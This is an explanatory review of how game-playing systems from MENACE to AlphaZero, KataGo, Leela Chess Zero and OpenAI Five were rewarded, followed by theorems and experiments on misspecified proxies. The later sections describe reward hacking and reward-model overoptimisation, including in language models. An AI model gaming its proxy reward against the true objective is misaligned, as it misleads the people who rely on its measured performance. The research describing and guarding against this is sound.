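On both of these Chomp boards, ordinary AlphaZero made a mistake on the first move of every game. On square boards, its example games contained no mistakes. The winning strategy there is much simpler. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Showing the network the last three positions instead of one didn't help on the rectangular boards.

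The program trained on the solver's moves also played imperfectly in some positions. On the 10×11 board, it made no mistakes in full games but found the best move in only 83 per cent of positions reached by random play. It had probably seen few such positions in training.

In ordinary AlphaZero's Connect Four games, the player to move was in a theoretically lost position 814 times and went on to win 117 times (14 per cent) because the opponent made a mistake. The reward for winning is correct for such a game but wrong as a label for the earlier position, and self-play trains the value network on these labels. In the version with the solver's moves, the share was 17 per cent, so better moves overall didn't make the labels more reliable.

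Kong and colleagues conclude that the learning signal from search and final results may be too weak to recover perfect play, but acknowledge that they haven't isolated this cause. They used only one search budget and one network design, and either could be the limit. Their experiment also doesn't test a different reward, because a solver's move gives the network the correct answer, which is far more information than any score for the result could provide.

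STRATAGEM, from Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, does change what the learner is paid for. It starts from SPIRAL and has GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would transfer to other problems. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens during the game. If A is SPIRAL's advantage, the new one is

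A·φ + 0.2ψ.

This formula can give a loss a positive advantage. Suppose the seats are equal, so that a loss has A = −1. If the reasoning was tied entirely to the game, φ is 0 and the loss has no penalty. If that reasoning also deepened from move to move, ψ is 1 and the advantage is +0.2, so training reinforces the losing moves. A loss with fully transferable reasoning and the same ψ gets −0.8. The grades also mean the game is no longer constant-sum, because both players can earn a high ψ. That may not matter to a designer who wants better reasoning and doesn't care who wins, but the formula would be a bad reward for a program meant to win.

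Feng and colleagues report that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a gain of three problems. They also reran SPIRAL for comparison. The model trained with it scored 45 per cent on the AMC, an easier competition, below the 50 per cent they measured for the untrained model. SPIRAL's own paper reports that the same base model rose from 42 to 62 per cent on that test. The two teams' results for SPIRAL differ by 17 points, more than the 15 points by which STRATAGEM beat it.

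## What rewards game-playing systems have used

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes how MENACE, a 1961 machine made of 287 matchboxes, learned to play noughts and crosses. It always moved first. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. An operator shook the box, and the bead that rolled to the front decided the move. After the game, the operator adjusted every box used, adding three beads of the chosen colour for a win, adding one for a draw, and removing one for a loss.

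MENACE changed the number of beads by 2V + 1, where V is the familiar +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Adding 1 does not change the best way to play, but it did change how the machine learned. The opening box held four beads for each of three moves (symmetry makes the other six squares equivalent to one of these), so each move started with a probability of 33 per cent. The table shows the probability of the chosen move after one game.

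| Result | Beads with the shift | New probability | Beads without it | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +3 | 47% | +2 | 43% |
| Draw | +1 | 38% | 0 | 33% |
| Loss | −1 | 27% | −2 | 20% |

Without the shift, MENACE would have learned nothing from a draw, which is the best result anyone can get against a perfect opponent. A loss would also have removed two beads, but the boxes for the machine's fourth move started with only one bead of each colour.

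With the shift, a move that wins 30 per cent of its games and loses the rest gains 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = 0.2 beads per game on average, so it becomes more common in its box even though it usually loses, until a better move overtakes it. Without the shift, it would lose 0.8 beads per game. Chung and colleagues found the same weakness in policy-gradient learning with all-positive rewards. The growing number of beads also made MENACE harder to teach, since one extra bead matters less in a box of 120 than in a box of 12.

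Michie wanted the last moves of a game to change fastest, because they are the most likely to have decided it. He therefore started with four beads of each colour in the boxes for the first move, then three, two and one in the boxes for later moves. In a box with three colours, one bonus bead raises a move's probability from 33 to 38 per cent at the first stage and from 33 to 50 per cent at the last.

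### Michie's running average

A computer simulation then played about one game a second. Instead of beads, the program stored the odds of each move. It multiplied these odds by a factor M after a win and divided them by M after a loss, with a larger M for moves near the end of the game. The program improved against an opponent that moved at random, but it never became infallible. Michie blamed reinforcements so strong that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions".

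He then changed the program to judge each result against the average of past results, μ, with recent games counting for more. The program multiplied the odds by M to the power V − μ. With M = 2, a draw multiplies the odds by 1.74 if the program usually loses and μ = −0.8, but by 0.57 if it usually wins and μ = 0.8. The average μ is an early example of a baseline, like the running average that SPIRAL keeps for each seat. MENACE in effect had a fixed baseline of −½, since 2V + 1 = 2(V + ½).

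Michie's average did more than reduce noise. Suppose there are two moves. The better one has a probability of 20 per cent and an average result of 0.6, and the other averages 0.4. Without a baseline, the average change in the logarithm of the better move's odds is proportional to

0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.20,

so the program drifts towards the worse move, simply because it plays that move more often. The average result is 0.44. Subtracting it gives 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.04 = +0.064, which has the right sign. In an ordinary policy-gradient update the baseline cancels out of the average, because each change is scaled by the probability of the moves not chosen. Michie's rule has no such scaling, so it needs the baseline to point in the right direction at all. His program updated the average only once every hundred games, and the 1963 paper gives no results for the new version.

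### Double wins in backgammon

Backgammon has no draws, but some wins count for more than others. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board wins a gammon, worth double the stake. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a neural network by self-play to estimate the chances of four results: a single win or a gammon for White, and the same for Black. The final reward was a list of four numbers recording which one happened. During the game, training moved each estimate towards the estimate for the next position, and at the end it moved the last estimate towards the actual result.

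The program played the move with the highest expected number of points:

P(single win) + 2P(gammon win) − P(single loss) − 2P(gammon loss).

A quiet plan that wins 55 per cent of the time, with no gammons, is worth 0.10 points. A bolder plan might win half its games, 20 per cent of all games by a gammon, and lose the other half, 5 per cent by a gammon. It is worth 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.15 points, so it is better for money play. In a match where each player needs one more point, the quiet plan is better because it wins more often. Because the network's four estimates are separate, gammons could be counted as single wins for such a game without retraining it. The estimates would be slightly off, though, because they come from games in which gammons were worth more than single wins.

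Tesauro gave the network no output for triple wins because they were so rare. Training also ignored the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game. A separate formula made the doubling decisions from the network's estimates. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The weaknesses he noticed were small errors in the endgame and in doubling.

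### AlphaZero

AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for material, speed or margin (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the probability of winning, which is enough for Go but doesn't account for draws.

For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a value v and a list of move probabilities p. Training reduces

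(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the final result for the player to move and π is the share of its search that the program spent on each move. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The first term is smallest when v equals the average result from such positions, which is P(win) − P(loss). The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the choices of the search. Every position in a game gets the same z, however far it is from the end, so there is no discount and a slow win is as good as a fast one.

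The size of the reward matters here, even though multiplying it leaves the best policy unchanged. With rewards of +10 and −10, the squared error would be 100 times larger while the second term stayed the same, so training would favor the network's value predictions over its move predictions. The search picks moves by adding a bonus for little-explored moves to the value, and that bonus would be smaller relative to the value. Anyone who changes the scale has to adjust the weights on both the squared error and the bonus.

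AlphaZero's developers stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a move limit and scored them as draws. For these two games, the network's input included the total number of moves played, so the network could learn that the limit makes only late positions lose value. Pardo and colleagues recommend this kind of input when a limit is part of the task.

In its main match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Over another 1,200 games from twelve popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program but still drew about three quarters of its games, so the value of a draw matters in chess. AlphaZero's single output can't distinguish a certain draw from a position that each side has a 50% chance of winning, because it is 0 for both.

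### Points and wins in Go

Go programs trained only to win often give away points once they are ahead. If one move leads to an expected margin of 20 points and a 98 per cent chance of winning, and another leads to an expected margin of 2 points and a 99 per cent chance, the program plays the second. Later in the game, every sensible move may have a winning probability above 99.9 per cent. The differences between moves are then smaller than the errors in the network's estimates, and the program may play a move that loses ten points because its reward doesn't depend on the margin.

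None of this costs the program games, but it is a nuisance for people who use it to analyse their own play, or who play it with a handicap. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore gave KataGo a second term. If x is the final margin in points, KataGo maximises the expected value of

u = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The sign is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the centre of the curve. The arctangent levels off in both directions, so the second term always stays between −c and +c. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. On a 19×19 board with x₀ = 0, the totals are:

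| Result | c = 0.5 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Win by 20 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Win by 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Loss by 1 | −1.02 | −1.01 |
| Loss by 20 | −1.26 | −1.21 |

The result counts for more than the margin, but KataGo will still give up some chance of winning for more points. For example, it might have to choose between a certain win by 1 point and a gamble that either wins by 20 or loses by 1. At c = 0.5, it should gamble if its chance of winning is above 89.4 per cent, and at c = 0.4 if it is above 91.3 per cent. The lower weight reduces the chance of winning it will give up for 19 more points from about 11 percentage points to about 9. The earlier gamble, which a program maximising its margin would take, has a 60 per cent chance of winning by 20 and otherwise loses by 5. At c = 0.5, that gamble is worth only 0.32 to KataGo, far less than the certain win.

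Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the final margin. If x₀ stayed at 0, a player 60 points ahead would gain only 0.0015 from one more point, because the curve is nearly flat there. Setting x₀ to 60 raises that gain to about 0.017. The value of a final margin therefore depends on x₀. A win by 20 is worth 1.26 when x₀ is 0 and exactly 1 when x₀ is 20. Within one search the game remains zero-sum, because the opponent's margin and x₀ are both the negatives of KataGo's.

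The network predicts the winner and the distribution of the final score separately, and the search combines them into u, so the weight can change without changing what the network has to predict. To test these predictions, Wu removed the score prediction along with a forecast of who would own each point on the board. After about two days of training, the program without them had an Elo rating of 1,139, compared with 1,329 for the full version, which had reached 1,139 in about 60 per cent of the training time. Such forecasts help because they give the network information that a lost game alone doesn't, about which part of the board it misjudged.

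That experiment is evidence for predicting the score, but not for rewarding it, because Wu did not remove the score term from the utility. The distinction may also explain why KataGo succeeded while Leela Zero Score, which was trained to maximise points, fell far behind its rival. KataGo learned about points without giving up many wins to gain them.

### Leela Chess Zero's separate outputs

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method. At first it also counted a draw as half a win and predicted a single number. According to Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, all its networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. The software had supported this since February of that year.

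In the post's example, a position has a 39.5 per cent chance of a win, 32.4 per cent of a draw and 28.1 per cent of a loss. It is worth 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557 under normal scoring, where a draw counts as half a win, and 0.395 if a draw counts as a loss. The three outputs also distinguish quiet positions from sharp ones. In one drawn game, Stockfish rated every position from move 22 onwards as exactly level, while Leela gave both sides real winning chances until about move 50.

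In March 2020 the Lc0 developers added a setting called the draw score, which lets the search seek or avoid draws. It also made Armageddon chess possible, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. They trained a network only on Armageddon games, in run T71.5. In a later post, the team reported that the results were disappointing because the draw score had little effect on which openings the engine chose, and because White's chances of winning from the starting position were too slim in Armageddon games between strong engines.

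Two features of the method may explain the first result. First, the main openings may all lead to a draw about 58 per cent of the time, which is roughly what recent networks predict from the starting position. Lowering the value of a draw would then lower the value of each opening by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Second, the predictions come from games in which a draw was worth half a point. Separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses let a designer change the draw value afterwards only if play stays much the same. A White player who must win will avoid lines that the training games treated as satisfactory, so the old draw rate no longer applies.

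The Armageddon run dealt with the second problem by training under the new rule, which counts a draw as a win for Black. But the results can still carry little information. If both players are strong and draws are common, Black wins nearly every game, so a network that always predicts a Black win is nearly always right.

Since April 2020 the network has also had a separate output that estimates how many moves remain. The search uses this estimate to choose between moves only once one side is clearly winning. This largely avoids the trade-off between speed and winning chances that a step penalty creates, although someone has to choose the threshold at which the search starts using the estimate.

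### Contempt for weaker opponents

A strong player should avoid an early draw against a weak one. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 250 points higher has an expected score of about 0.81 per game, so agreeing to a draw gives up about 0.31 points. A designer could lower the draw value to discourage such draws. But a program that values a draw at 0.3 will choose any gamble with more than a 30 per cent chance of winning over a draw, even against an equally strong opponent.

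Leela's version 0.30 introduced a more targeted setting called contempt. It keeps the value of a draw at one half but changes the engine's predicted chances of a win, draw or loss if play continues. The user enters the playing strength of one side and the difference in rating, and the engine adjusts those chances to match. Suppose its network predicts 20 per cent wins, 60 per cent draws and 20 per cent losses, for a score of 0.5. Against a weaker opponent the adjusted figures might be 50, 40 and 10 per cent, for a score of 0.7. The engine then avoids a draw by repetition because playing on has a higher predicted score.

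The developers tested contempt in games where Leela started without some of its pieces. It still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop. They suggest a setting of 250 points for games without a knight. If an engine's evaluation assumed perfect replies, it would rate most moves in such a position as equally lost. Allowing for mistakes lets the engine look for moves that invite them.

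Lc0's WDL contempt depends on an accurate model of how ratings translate into results, and the first model was wrong. The developers explain in *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* that they had based it on engine matches, which start from deliberately unbalanced openings. To simulate a 2700-rated player against one rated 2300, a user of version 0.30 had to enter 2750 and 2550. A bug also weakened the contempt effect in networks that predict many draws. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler had made a series of videos with settings of 2700 and 2300 at half strength. Under the corrected model in version 0.31, those settings were equivalent to about 2300 against 1950 at full strength, probably much more contempt than he had intended.

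Contempt also removes the safety of minimax play. A line that scores well because the engine expects the opponent to make a mistake may be bad against an opponent who doesn't. For this reason, the developers offer settings between the realistic and the objective evaluation, and warn that higher settings gradually push the engine towards overplaying its position.

### Paying for progress in Dota 2 and StarCraft

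A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. Two teams of five heroes collect gold and experience, destroy each other's buildings and win by destroying the enemy's main one. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in 2019, acted about 7.5 times a second and so made some 20,000 decisions per game. Waiting for the result would have left it with one reward for all of them, so OpenAI paid for progress as well. OpenAI's 2019 paper lists about twenty weights, including these:

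| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | whole team |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | one hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |

The last weight is negative to correct for double counting, since a kill also brings rewards for gold and experience. The reward for 300 gold alone is 1.8, so the net reward for a kill is still well above zero.

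OpenAI then adjusted these rewards. It multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late rewards would otherwise outweigh early ones. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes therefore earned 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3. OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward, which made the game zero-sum. Without this step, both teams could have done well by collecting gold without fighting.

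The third adjustment, called team spirit, decided how much the heroes shared. Hero i received

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average,

where τ runs from 0 to 1. If one hero earns 5 and the others nothing, τ = 0.3 gives that hero 3.8 and each of the others 0.3. At τ = 1 everyone gets 1. The total is 5 either way. Selfish rewards make it easier to learn which hero's action earned what, while shared ones make a hero willing to sacrifice itself for the team. OpenAI started with a low τ and raised it during training.

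In the version OpenAI described in 2018, it also raised the discount factor γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, so the time after which a reward loses half its value grew from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Even with the higher γ, a win 20,000 steps away was worth only 0.25 per cent of its full value at the start of the game, so early decisions depended almost entirely on the rewards for progress.

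These rewards were not potential-based. A hero kept its reward for gold after spending the gold, for example, so the rewards did not cancel out over a game, and no theorem guaranteed that the best policy under them was the one that won most often. In practice, collecting gold and destroying buildings correlate with winning closely enough that the system became extremely strong. OpenAI also trained an agent for one-against-one games on the result alone. It learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for part of the training, but still reached a semi-professional level. The experiment suggests that rewarding progress mainly sped up learning, at least in the smaller game.

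DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so that the reward would match the true goal of winning. An agent that starts from random play would almost never find a sound strategy in such a game, so AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players. Throughout later training, it received a penalty for departing from the imitated policy.

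AlphaStar also received auxiliary rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. One measured how closely the order of its first buildings and units matched the human's, and others compared what it had built overall. Each was active only a quarter of the time and had its own value function, separate from the one that estimated who would win. These rewards are not neutral either, since an agent may earn them with an opening that isn't the best available. DeepMind used them to maintain a wide range of strategies, and reported that human data was critical to AlphaStar's strength.

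### Draw values that language models chose

In these systems, people decided what a draw was worth. In *Agent Plasticity*, language models did so for chess engines that they had written themselves. The models' weights stayed fixed, and after each round of 16 training games a model could revise its code and notes. The experiment scored a draw as half a win but left the value used inside the engine's search to the model. Claude Opus 5 made this value depend on how the game was going, in hundredths of a pawn:

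| Engine's evaluation | Value of a draw |
|---|---|
| −250 or worse | +120 |
| −249 to −80 | +40 |
| −79 to +79 | 0 |
| +80 to +249 | −40 |
| +250 or better | −90 |

The rule came after three training games in which the engine had saved half a point by repeating moves in a losing position. In a later game, the engine tried to repeat moves again. Then, when it was more than six pawns behind, it gave away its queen. Stockfish captured the queen, which left the engine with no legal move. Because the engine was not in check, the game was a draw by stalemate.

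The rows for good positions are questionable. An engine that is winning will already play on rather than accept a draw worth 0. If a draw is worth −90, the engine will also refuse one when its only alternative is a line it evaluates at −80. That may be sensible against an opponent who makes mistakes, as with Leela's contempt, but here the draw value depends on the evaluation, not on the opponent.

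Claude Fable 5's rule, which raised the value of a draw as the move limit approached, also affected a later game. The engine avoided losing until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124, then delivered checkmate on move 136. The win depended on that mistake, but the rule may have prolonged the game enough for the mistake to happen.

Over twenty rounds, Fable 5's score in games it could not review rose from 37.5 to about 73 per cent, and Opus 5's from 25 to about 66 per cent. These gains can't be credited to the draw values, because the models changed many other things. Fable 5, for example, also gave its engine more time in endgames and a special search for escaping from check. The researchers report no test that isolates the effect of the draw values, though they did test a different change this way. GPT-5.6 Sol had put a bad queen move on a list of moves to avoid, and when the researchers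 deleted that entry, the engine played the move again.

The history of stronger systems has the same gap. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, and its strength could be due to its search, its network or the amount of practice as much as to its +1/0/−1 rewards. KataGo used a different utility and surpassed ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation, but the two systems differed in many other ways. Some researchers have argued that TD-Gammon succeeded mainly because of backgammon itself and self-play, and tested this by training a similar network with simple hill climbing. Rewards that failed are also much less likely to become famous, so any given choice appears to work more often than it does.

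If a system plays well, its reward was good enough for that game, algorithm and amount of training. Testing whether one half is the best draw value for training a chess program would require training several programs that differ only in that value and ranking them all under ordinary tournament scoring. None of the accounts of these systems includes such a comparison.

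## Theorems and experiments on misspecified rewards

OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agents for gaining gold because gold usually helps a team win. Winning was the true objective, and gold was part of the proxy reward, which is the reward the agents received. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies this definition to language models. Different numbers alone don't make a proxy misspecified, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

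An agent is reward hacking when it raises the proxy reward in a way that lowers or ignores the true objective. Theorists have worked out which proxies make this possible, and experiments give some idea of when it happens.

### Proxies that can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as equal when the true objective doesn't.

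Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Any plan that scores higher under this proxy cleans at least one more rewarded room, which offsets the loss if the robot skips the kitchen.

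That stops being true once the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, it earns a proxy reward of 1 and the owner gets 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time, it earns 0.9 and the owner gets 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward, even though the owner gets more from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each reward therefore defines a direction in which changing these counts improves the return. If two rewards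 define different directions, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and randomising makes such a change possible. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them.

The result also applies to draw values. Values of ⅓ and ½ both place a draw between a loss and a win, but they rank some gambles differently, so a program trained on one is hackable with respect to the other.

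Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, and at least two of them have different visit counts, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They concede that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if switching to the policy with the higher proxy reward loses almost no true reward, or if no learning algorithm would ever find the policies involved.

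### Leaving out something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study incomplete proxies. In their model, several valuable features of the world compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of these features. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further to gain more of a feature that the proxy counts.

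One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, none can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality:

| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total value |
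|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Free resources used up | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way, but the total value ends below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go further and give conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. One condition is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this may not be possible. If all four features in the example started at 3, the total would rise from 12 to 14.1, so maximising the proxy would have helped. Neth also points out that the theorem doesn't cover measures of value with a worst possible level, so it doesn't apply to a board game where nothing is worse than losing.

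Neth suggests a condition that is easier to check. If the proxy omits a feature that is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, then maximising the proxy ends in a worse state than the present.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave the omitted features unchanged, so that a suitable proxy rises only when the total value does. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it counts the features that currently matter most. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the omitted features, and that designers often omit features because they can't measure them.

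### More capable agents, lower true reward

These theorems don't predict when a particular agent will go wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine misspecified proxies in four simulated environments and trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes on each. Their proxies have three kinds of error. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong weights, an ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, and a scope error measures the quantity in too small an area. The last column shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew:

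| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Type | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Covid policy | Health cost too low | Misweighting | No fall |
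| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Smooth movement counted too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Gradual fall |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Proxies with the wrong weights lowered the true reward in one case out of four, and proxies that substituted a different quantity lowered it in three out of four, but these are too few cases to establish a pattern.

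The traffic task that used average speed as the reward shows how a sudden fall can happen. The agent controls cars joining a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone then drives at 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15 and a kilometre takes 67 seconds. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 20, the average speed rises to 19, but the average trip lengthens to 80 seconds if the stopped car arrives ten minutes late. A small network may never find the second policy, but a network that finds it switches to it completely.

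Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but with longer training both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell. In a traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

A designer can't rule out these problems by checking that the two rewards are correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, and it was usually strongly positive, even where hacking occurred. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy more suspicious than an acceptable one. One detector scored 89 per cent on one task but 45 per cent on another, which is worse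 than guessing.

The five failures out of nine don't indicate how often ordinary rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues built every proxy to be wrong. Whether the insulin case is a failure also depends on whose objective counts as true. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. At the prices in the experiment, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who can afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network's treatment.

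### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models often can't write the reward by hand. Instead, they train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

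Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

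α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

They chose the first formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6). It then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

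Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so the improvement came from a lower β. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak gold score from 3.1 to 5.0. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

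Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with a higher proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each extra proxy point adds only half a point of gold on average, but the average gold score never goes down. The observed fall requires errors that get worse as the policy's answers become less like the proxy's training data, or errors that the policy learns to exploit.

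Later work extended these results without overturning them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true objective. The reinforcement learning formula fitted its results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers still lack an explicit formula for the effect of the amount of preference data.

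The effect of the policy's own size is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that larger policies often hacked more, but Gao and colleagues found almost the same over-optimisation with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists both findings and a third, that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on preferences. The third finding fits Gao and colleagues' results if a model trained this way is treated as its own reward model, because a larger model is then also a better proxy. The first two may differ because Pan and colleagues trained from scratch on fixed, flawed rewards, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write good answers. Gao and colleagues also tested only two policy sizes, which is too few to rule out a sudden change in a larger model.

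### Why more optimisation eventually hurts

The rise and fall in true return also occurs in problems small enough to solve exactly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated grids, trees and random environments, drew true rewards at random, and paired each with ten proxies at increasing distances from it. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The fall was less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards.

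They explain the fall with the same geometry of visit counts that Skalse and colleagues used. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. An optimiser starting inside the solid moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true return.

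The same effect occurs in two dimensions when a worker divides ten hours between useful jobs, which take two hours each, and useless jobs, which take one. The proxy reward is 1 for either kind, while the true return counts only useful jobs. The worker starts with one of each and increases both equally, because that raises the proxy return fastest. When the hours run out, the worker is doing 3.3 of each, and the true return has risen from 1 to 3.3. After that, the worker can raise the proxy return only by replacing useful jobs with twice as many useless ones. The worker ends up doing ten useless jobs, with a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0.

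Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. A designer who believes that the angle between the true and proxy rewards is at most θ should stop as soon as

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward.

The distance is between visit counts, and the size is the length of the reward vector after removing any part that no policy can affect. In the worker's case, the angle is 45 degrees and the length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance falls from 1.41 to 0.45 at the turn, so the rule stops the worker there, where the true return is highest.

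The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the supposedly useless jobs had been the valuable ones, the angle would still have been 45 degrees, and the rule would have stopped the worker at 3.3 instead of 10. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so it guards against the worse one. It protects the designer only if θ is an upper limit, and the visit counts are hard to work out in large environments.

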